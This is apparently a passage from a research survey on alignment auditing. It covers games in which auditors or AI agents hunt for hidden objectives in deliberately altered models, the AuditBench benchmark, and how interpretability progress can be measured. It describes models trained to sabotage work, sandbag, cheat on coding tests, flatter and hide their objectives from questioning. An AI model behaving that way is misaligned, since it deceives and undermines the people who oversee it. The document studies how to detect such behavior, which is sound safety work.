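*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a game that tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results.

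Bowman identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was hard to find among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder problems. Bowman found it by reading the conversations that the agent had scored as most concerning.

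The game was much easier than the other two because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The audit also relied on the models' behavior and written reasoning instead of their activations. It is therefore a good example of what human judgment adds to an automated audit, but it provides no evidence for or against interpretability tools.

### Three successes in four

Three wins by four teams is a success rate of 75%, but so few teams leave the true rate very uncertain. If each team has the same probability *p* of winning, the usual exact method finds the lowest and highest values of *p* that are still reasonably compatible with the result. At the lower limit, three or more teams would win only 2.5% of the time:

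4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

At the upper limit, at least one team would lose only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 19% to 99%. Even that range assumes the teams were alike and independent, but one had less access than the others. The interval also applies only to other teams investigating the same model. Because only one objective was planted, the game provides no estimate of how often auditors would find a different one.

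The result shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective under these conditions. A single win would have been enough to show this, because nobody could produce the list of 52 flaws by luck. Yes-or-no games are much easier to win by guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of AISI's five models would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half of the time, so the blue team's poor scores aren't good evidence that it did worse than chance. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), where a blue team has to say which of two similar models is compromised, a guess is right half of the time.

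| Game | What counts as a success | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | A team finds the objective | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2025, without training | The team classifies a model correctly | 1 of 5 | 1–72% |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2025, with training | The team classifies a model correctly | 2 of 5 | 5–85% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | The auditor classifies a model correctly | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |

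The intervals for the last three rows treat the models as independent tests. Each game had a single blue team or auditor, so the intervals are too narrow for predicting how other auditors would perform.

The Anthropic game also can't prove statistically that training data made the difference. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team without data. The winners reached their answer through the planted documents, which is much better evidence that the data mattered. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

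Measuring progress this way would take far more teams. To estimate a success rate of about 75% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need around 72 teams. If a new tool raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, a major improvement, they would need about 58 teams with the tool and 58 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the Anthropic game, objects to such comparisons because he thinks a method usually either works on a particular planted objective or doesn't, so its success rate will often be close to 0% or 100%. If he is right, four teams working on one model provide little more than a single observation, so researchers need only a few teams per model but many different models.

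### Auditors who can't play twice

Making more altered models would take a lot of work. In the discussion of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks estimated that the altered Haiku took the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work. He guessed he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months, partly because the method for training on synthetic documents now exists.

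The auditors are harder to replace. Once they learn the answer, they can't investigate the same model blind again, so a researcher can't give the same team a better tool and measure the improvement. New teams may be more or less skilled than the old ones, and anyone who reads the published answer can't take part blind either. Marks accepts that games which can be played only once can't serve as a measure of progress. His solution is to use AI agents as auditors, because they can start again without memory of the answer. Marks, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that their agents uncovered a model's hidden goal.

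### Planted and natural misbehavior

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. In the Anthropic game, a small part of the training data described exactly what was wrong, which auditors can't expect in real cases. Marks also points out that the model was trained on documents containing many explicit statements of its own objective. Without a prompt, it revealed something about reward-model flaws in 2.4% of the texts it generated. He expects this would have dropped to almost zero if the red team had mixed the documents into the model's original training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that more realistic training often makes planted behavior harder to detect.

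Planting a behavior can also make it harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models could do it without planning it in writing. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might write out its reasoning about when to underperform, and an auditor could read it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that had helped in auditing games also help with behavior that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. An AI agent saw conversations like this one and had to predict whether an edit would change the behavior. Activation oracles, SAEs and a third tool that describes activations in words all failed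 to improve its predictions. The task differs from an audit because the agent already knows which behavior to explain, but the result is still a reason to doubt that success on planted behavior carries over.

Anthropic's later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models is more direct evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviors, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Auditors of a new model have to find the situations that provoke bad behavior, whereas in a game the red team has already confirmed that such situations exist.

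## AuditBench and audits run by AI agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken et al., July 2025) made the Anthropic auditing game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. The agent was a language model that could chat with the altered model, search its training data and examine its activations. Researchers can run such an agent many times with and without a tool, and treat the difference in success rate as the tool's value. The same comparison could take more than a hundred teams of people.

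### The first AI investigators

The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis and stay with it. When Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Some of that improvement probably comes just from making more attempts. Even four independent runs, each with a 13% chance, would include at least one success about 43% of the time:

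1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the agent's win. This is a better result for interpretability than the human game's, but it comes from a single planted objective, and the researchers tested the agent on the same game they had used to develop it. The agent also failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of its work during a long investigation, so a tool that helps it may not help a human auditor.

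The same project produced two other agents. One builds tests for a behavior a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, although a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic used this agent in its audit of Claude 4, and some of its findings appear in the system card, the safety report published with the model. They include a pattern Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which was identified from the model's written output rather than its activations.

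### 14 behaviors in 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from one altered model to 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model argues against AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws, and another gives nothing but positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

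The researchers planted every behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and on documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. The weaker method shows a model example answers that reveal nothing, and the stronger one also shows it confessions as examples to avoid. With 14 behaviors, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In Sheshadri and colleagues' original release, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this extra training and about 2% after the stronger version. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

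The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and it gets at most one additional tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. With 16 runs on each model, the score for a tool is

success rate = successful runs / (56 × 16)

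This scoring is lenient because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. An agent that always submitted the same ten guesses, without talking to the model, would score 29% if they covered four of the 14 behaviors. That agent's score would be a useful baseline. Because all 56 models have a planted behavior, AuditBench also can't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. Such false accusations were the human team's main weakness in the sandbagging game.

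### The investigator's tools

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations, which were chat alone and chat with one of 12 tools.

| Type | What it adds to ordinary chat | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Other ways of getting text from the model | Writing the start of its answer; having it write the user's messages; having it continue plain text; reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program |
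| Scaffolded black-box | A second language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time | Answer starts; user messages; plain text |
| White-box | Readings of activations, or answers produced while activations are altered | SAE features; activation oracles; the logit lens; two kinds of steering |

The logit lens uses the matrix that normally produces the model's output to convert an activation from a middle layer directly into its highest-scoring words.

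### Results, and a correction

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. The best tool's 22.5-point gain is far larger than random variation between runs would produce. However, with a given tool, the investigator often finds a particular behavior nearly every time or almost never, so 16 runs on one model are not 16 independent tests. Each behavior accounts for about 7 points of the total score, so the best tool's gain equals roughly three extra behaviors.

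These are corrected figures. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 37% for chat alone. They later scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts for unintended behavior and found that in 20.3% of them the model continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these came from models with the stronger training against confession, because some of that training data contained user messages where the model's answers should have been. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

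The fault could have affected the audits, because one of the black-box tools is designed to elicit invented user messages, which can reveal what a model's training conversations were about. When the scaffolded version of that tool was used on the model that favors Anthropic's staff, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 16 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped in this case. In the original results, the scaffolded tools for user messages and plain text were the two best overall.

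White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On harder models, the tools lowered it. The gain of 6.7 points is small for a group of only 14 models, since always finding one behavior that the investigator used to miss would add 7.1 points. In the original results, activation oracles raised detection of the anti-regulation behavior in this group from 0 to 14 of 16 runs, which alone adds about 6 points to their average. The oracles also beat chat alone on seven other behaviors.

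SAEs brought little benefit overall, though in the corrected results they raised detection from 1 to 8 of 16 runs in one case. In an example from the original version, an SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government in an anti-regulation model, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. The investigator succeeded in 3 of 16 runs with the SAE, in none without it, and in all 16 with the scaffolded tool for user messages.

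That anti-regulation model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. They chose settings, such as how many SAE features to filter out, by checking which gave good evidence on those 12 models. Six of the 14 easiest models are among the 12, but none of the models with the stronger training against confession are. Some of the white-box gain on the easiest group may therefore come from this tuning.

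### Was it a fair contest?

The design of the tools put some white-box methods at a disadvantage. The investigator could give the scaffolded tools a hint and get back up to 100 new responses related to it. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, so the investigator couldn't inspect the model's activations during a conversation that looked suspicious. The SAE had also been trained on the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for anything the model learned when the hidden behavior was planted. No configuration used a second model to write 100 ordinary chat messages, so it's hard to tell how much of the scaffolded tools' lead comes from the unusual ways of prompting and how much from the number of prompts.

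In another respect, the comparison favored white-box tools. The models were trained to resist confessing under two kinds of black-box attack, prompts and answer starts, but not to hide anything from an SAE or an oracle. One commenter had expected this to give white-box tools an unfair advantage, and considered their failure to benefit significant evidence against using current interpretability methods in audits. Another agreed but thought the evidence counted mainly against these particular methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals. The second view fits the experiment better, because the investigator had little control over three of the white-box tools, though even on that view the results count against the tools that exist now.

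### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools outside of an investigation. In one test, they showed Haiku all of a tool's output at once and asked for ten guesses. In another, a language model that knew the hidden behavior judged whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Several tools that did well on such tests did not improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

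One cause was that the investigator underused good tools. It typically had the model write user messages only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use the tool often. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helped by automating this work. Without scaffolding, writing the start of answers was no better than chat alone, and having the model write user messages was only modestly better.

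A tool can also distract the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misconduct it hadn't engaged in, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. When the investigator was given Petri's reports, it reliably found the behaviors that Petri had uncovered, such as a tendency to become more enthusiastic over a long conversation. But it stopped exploring on its own and missed other behaviors that it would normally have found with chat. Its overall success rate was about the same as without the reports.

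Even relevant evidence may not lead an investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on programming tasks by writing code that works only for the known test cases. The SAE showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating. A judge who knows the answer can easily recognize such a feature as a clue, so tests that use such a judge overstate how useful a tool will be to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

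### Gain over the same investigator

A success rate on AuditBench measures the investigator and the tool together. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers have to subtract the same investigator's success rate without it.

Suppose one investigator succeeds in 35% of runs with chat alone and 45% with an SAE. A more capable investigator released a year later succeeds in 60% and 65%. The score with the SAE has risen by 20 points, but the SAE's contribution has fallen from 10 points to 5. A chart of the best score each year would show improvement even if the interpretability tools had not improved.

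In the 2025 experiment, pooling many runs raised the success rate from 13% to 42%, with the same tools and the same altered model. This 29-point increase is larger than the gain from the best tool on AuditBench, and none of it reflects a better understanding of the model.

The gain can also depend on the investigator. A stronger investigator may need a tool less, because it finds more behaviors by asking good questions. It may also use the tool better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the tool-to-agent gap could narrow as agents improve. Researchers who compare an old tool with a new one therefore need to test both with the same investigator and the same budget. AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens excludes what the tools return, so a tool that returns 100 responses at once gives the investigator much more material without using up more of the limit.

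### Traces that planting leaves behind

White-box tools may owe part of their success to the way researchers plant behaviors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted behaviors, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the planted behavior. At the middle layer, they computed the average difference in activations for each of the first five tokens:

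δ = average of (h_planted − h_original)

These averages were easy to interpret, even though a behavior that appears only in certain situations should leave little trace on unrelated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words decoded from δ included "culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added δ to its activations as it answered, it wrote about baking a cake.

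An agent based on GPT-5 used these readings and five exchanges with the models to identify the general subject of the planted training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Details were harder to find. The agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so on 1%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. Every planted text has the same theme, so a model can predict those texts better by keeping the theme active all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the original model's value. The models then got worse at predicting the planted texts, and two of the three got better at predicting unrelated ones. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. When they mixed the planted texts with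 an equal amount of web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, though in one model the mixing also weakened the planted facts.

These findings may also help explain the pattern on AuditBench. The models trained on documents saw only texts about the planted behavior, while half of the conversations used to train the others were ordinary. If mixing in ordinary data removes traces of training there too, white-box tools may have done better on the document-trained models partly because those models' activations carried clearer signs of the training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems developed more diffusely.

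None of the 12 tools on AuditBench compares a model with its original version, which is the most direct way to detect these traces. The comparison is realistic in that developers usually have earlier versions of their own models. But a high score on models with planted behaviors would be weak evidence of how well the method detects behavior that arises in ordinary training.

### How construction changes the audit

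A model with a planted behavior, called a "model organism", can also be unrealistic because the training damaged its other abilities. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should check for this before using a model organism to test interpretability tools. They want it to keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, reason in a similar style, and have activations that don't reveal the planted behavior.

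To see whether these qualities affect audits, they trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions. One group tended to choose low doses for Asian patients, another favored aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. An AI auditor investigated 163 models that reliably showed their bias, three times each. It could question the model, read its reasoning and use the Jacobian lens, SAE features or steering towards honesty.

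All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Without white-box tools, the auditor tended to succeed more often with models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

Damage to a model's abilities could make a white-box tool look either better or worse. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy produced more bias-related words in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability produced fewer such words (−0.40). Wang and colleagues also reanalyzed 19 planted models from Szablewski and colleagues and found that the logit lens worked better on models that kept more general knowledge (0.76). The models differ in several ways, so these correlations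 don't prove that the damage changed the results.

Retraining seems to have damaged AuditBench's models only slightly. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of them, which kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests. Comparing their responses with the original's also revealed some unintended faults, such as invented facts and off-topic remarks, which an investigator might mistake for the planted behavior.

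One way to limit the damage is to average a planted model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

At q = 0.8, a model that Wang and colleagues tested showed its age bias about as often as before, and its other abilities moved back towards the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak.

They advise against mixing in other data, the remedy Minder and colleagues recommend. In all six of their comparisons, adding general chat data made a model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's, for example because the model began writing in bullet points. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Minder and colleagues mixed in web text, which doesn't teach a style of answering, and their models had strong traces to remove. The medical models had almost none before any mixing, so testing them couldn't have revealed the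 benefit.

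## Comparing scores across years

Scores from two different years show a trend only if something connects the two measurements. The simplest approach is to run this year's methods on the old test, with the same models, texts and judge. However, a test becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. Researchers can then switch to a new test and use the results of methods that took both to determine how much harder the new one is.

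### Linking two tests

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses overlap to track the abilities of AI models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that educational testers developed for comparing students who sat different exams. If *C* is a model's capability, *D* a benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, the expected score is

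score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point.

Suppose three models took two tests, and both tests have a slope of 1:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, from 2023 | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q, from 2024 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R, from 2026 | – | 73% | 4 |

P and R have no test in common, but Q took both the old test and the new one, so its scores put P and R on the same scale. With the old test's difficulty set at 0, P's 50% on that test gives it a capability of 0 and Q's 88% gives it 2. Q's 27% on the new test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 3. R's 73% on the new test puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4.

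The result depends heavily on Q's score on the new test. If a better prompt had raised that score to 50%, the new test's estimated difficulty would be 2 and R's estimated capability would be 3. Including more models that took both tests would help average out such errors. A test is also a poor link between years when models score near its ceiling. R should score about 98% on the old test, and a model two units more capable should score 99.8%, a difference that noise could easily hide.

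Using a single scale also means assuming that the tests measure roughly the same ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of 17 benchmarks is 0.73, which supports the assumption for AI models. The assumption fails for people, because most do almost perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles but hardly better than chance on hard science questions. Many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore uses four scales.

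Different testers can get different scores on the same benchmark. Epoch AI ran one benchmark 16 times, and its average score of 0.55 differed from scores that others had published. It attributes this to differences in settings, but testers often don't report the prompt they used. Epoch AI calls its linking method "just an early attempt".

### The capability side

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 (March 2023) an ECI of 125.8 and GPT-5 (August 2025) an ECI of 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave OpenAI's model of that name an ECI of 167.

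METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR reported 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This scale has therefore reached a ceiling too. It also depends more on coding than the ECI does, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

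### Why interpretability scores are hard to link

A capability benchmark tests a model, and researchers who still have access to that model years later can run it on a new test. An interpretability score usually depends on a method, the model it explains and often a judge, so changing any of them can change the score.

Researchers have tested few methods on several of the benchmarks. A method for finding circuits can't be scored on SAEBench, and MIB has no test of steering. SAEs come closest to serving as Q, since they have been tested on SAEBench, MIB, AxBench and AuditBench. But these were different SAEs, for models ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.3 70B, so they don't count as a single test subject. Coverage is thin even within one benchmark, as the gaps in MIB's 2025 competition results showed.

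Interpretability metrics also agree with each other less than capability benchmarks do. Chanin found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between SAEBench's metrics, even for very different SAEs, while Epoch AI found 0.73 between capability benchmarks. Part of the gap may come from which SAEs and models were compared, because rankings agree more easily when the items ranked differ a lot in quality. But Matryoshka SAEs rank in the middle on reconstruction and first on disentanglement, and no single scale can reproduce both results.

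The choice of models is another difficulty. SAEBench's main comparisons use models of 160 million and 2 billion parameters, and the largest model in MIB has 8 billion. Keeping these models fixed makes scores comparable across years, but rising scores would then show only that researchers were getting better at explaining small models from 2024 or earlier. The ECI, by contrast, tracks the best model available at the time. Adding a larger model would require running the old methods on it too, and those methods may be tuned to the earlier models. For example, the whole-path method in MIB's competition did well on GPT-2 small but not on Qwen.

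Some scores are hard to compare across years for simpler reasons. Explanation scores can rise just because the judge changed, and scores on the Mary-and-John task in MIB were already close to the maximum at launch, which left little room for later gains.

### From 1.7% to 70% of neurons

The biggest recent claim of progress shows why it matters to link scores from different years. In 2023 Nick Cammarata worked on OpenAI's study of the neurons in GPT-2 XL and interpreted only 1.7% of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In October 2026, now at the startup Goodfire and using modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, is roughly 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately.

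The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, praises the work but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The 70% figure is a better comparison because the model is the same, and with 500 neurons the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. But the standard for success has changed. The 2023 study graded explanations by how well they predicted activations, while the new figure depends on judging whether everything a neuron responds to belongs to one main meaning.

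Critics dispute that decision. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one meaning with offshoots. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed.

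A linking experiment could show how much of the rise is real. Researchers could use today's tools to write new explanations for the 400 neurons that Chen rescored, then have the same open Llama judge score them on the same texts. A much higher average would be progress on the old scale, regardless of how one defines a single meaning.

### Why a ratio has no meaning

Comparing the percentage growth of interpretability and AI capabilities scores is an unreliable way to tell whether interpretability is keeping up, because the result depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On that scale, the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, from 150 to 167, is 11%. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same benchmark results would give a rise from 50 to 67, or 34%. An explanation score that rose 23% over the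 same period would have grown twice as fast as capabilities on the first scale but more slowly on the second.

The ECI does let readers compare gaps between scores. On either scale, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5 is 85% as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But that percentage depends on the formula Epoch AI chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as going from 85 to 100.

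METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled work and has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that GPT-5's was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. But interpretability scores are correlations, error rates and shares of successful audits, none of which can be converted into hours of work.

Dates are easier to compare. One measure is the delay between a model's release and the first published analysis of its internals. Wang and colleagues published their circuit in GPT-2 small almost four years after the model's release. For Chinchilla, the delay was 16 months. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. It used a natural language autoencoder, which is trained to translate activations into text detailed enough to reconstruct them. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested more than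 5% of the time that the model suspected a test, though in most of them the model almost never said so.

By this measure, the delay at Anthropic has disappeared, but the analyses differ greatly in depth. Wang and colleagues explained the steps behind one behavior, while Anthropic used a tool to describe what the model seemed to be representing at a given moment. Access also affects the delay, because outsiders can't examine a closed model before its release and usually can't afterwards. The delay would be more informative if researchers kept the analysis the same, for example by recording how long it took to publish a circuit of a given faithfulness for the same task in each new open model.

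### Goals with dates

Dario Amodei announced the best-known target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Anthropic, which he runs, aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and described the situation as a race.

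Amodei's goal that interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027 is hard to check because he didn't specify which problems count, what detection rate is reliable or how many false alarms are acceptable. On AuditBench, an AI investigator found the hidden behavior in 58% of runs with its best tool. That is more than half, but the tool was black-box, meaning it didn't examine the model's internals, and the behaviors were planted.

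*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to the essay, disputes the view, which its author once held, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Forecasts from other people would be useful, but writers have tended to use Amodei's estimate instead. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes a projection of 5 to 10 years to "AI companies" but cites only his essay.

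Anthropic set a more specific goal in its February 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is part of a revised safety policy that also dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked the required safeguards (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Under the goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company's alignment assessments would use interpretability by October 1, 2026, to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, compared with high confidence in the other parts, partly because analyzing a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

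Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards include evidence from it. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. But the company didn't say whether it had met the more demanding part of the goal, which was for interpretability to reveal something that behavioral tests missed.

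Another goal on the same roadmap was much easier to judge. Anthropic had promised an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as its bug bounty participants. It tested the system on 8 questions against 3 generations of safeguards, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 cases. An interpretability goal could take the same form, with a fixed set of models and a score to beat, set by auditors who see only the models' behavior. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) contains no dated interpretability goal after the October changes, although the company plans to publish more about its alignment goals.

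The research priorities behind such goals have also changed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models but now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. After changes like these, researchers are unlikely to keep rerunning tests designed for their earlier aims.

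### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests whether interpretability can predict when a strong model will fail. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest in which AI models solve difficult math problems. The competition was planned for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, with the announcement scheduled for July 2026.

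Each test item consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. Entrants predict whether the model will still be right after such changes. One problem, for example, gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The organizers wrote a program that computes the answer for any permitted side lengths, so they can generate as many variants as they need. If the model fails on most of them, the correct label is "not robust". The organizers leave out unclear cases, and an entry's score is the share of labels it predicts correctly.

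The organizers planned a private test of 30 problems and at least eight leading AIMO models, for about 240 items. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to accommodate methods such as SAEs that take a lot of computation to train. Because the labels come from behavior, the organizers don't need to know the correct description of a model's internals, and they can add new models as they appear.

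The published scores are for two baselines that Štefánik and colleagues tested on sample data with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe on the model's activations reached 58.4% accuracy (±7.5), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69.2% (±10.1). Random guessing would score 50%, so the lower end of the probe's range is barely above chance. The rules allow entries to use token probabilities and other black-box statistics, so an entry could win without interpreting anything. To measure what interpretability adds, the organizers would have to compare the best white-box entry with the best black-box one.

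Small differences between entries will mean little. At 70% accuracy, 240 independent items would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way. These items aren't independent, because each problem appears with several models. The organizers plan to calculate intervals by resampling items, which could make the results look more precise than they are. Resampling whole problems would avoid this.

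The organizers planned to release a final leaderboard by December 1, 2026, and hold a workshop later that month. Entries are self-contained programs that run on the organizers' computers, so the organizers could rerun the 2026 entries on a later edition's new problems and models and use the scores to link the two years' results.
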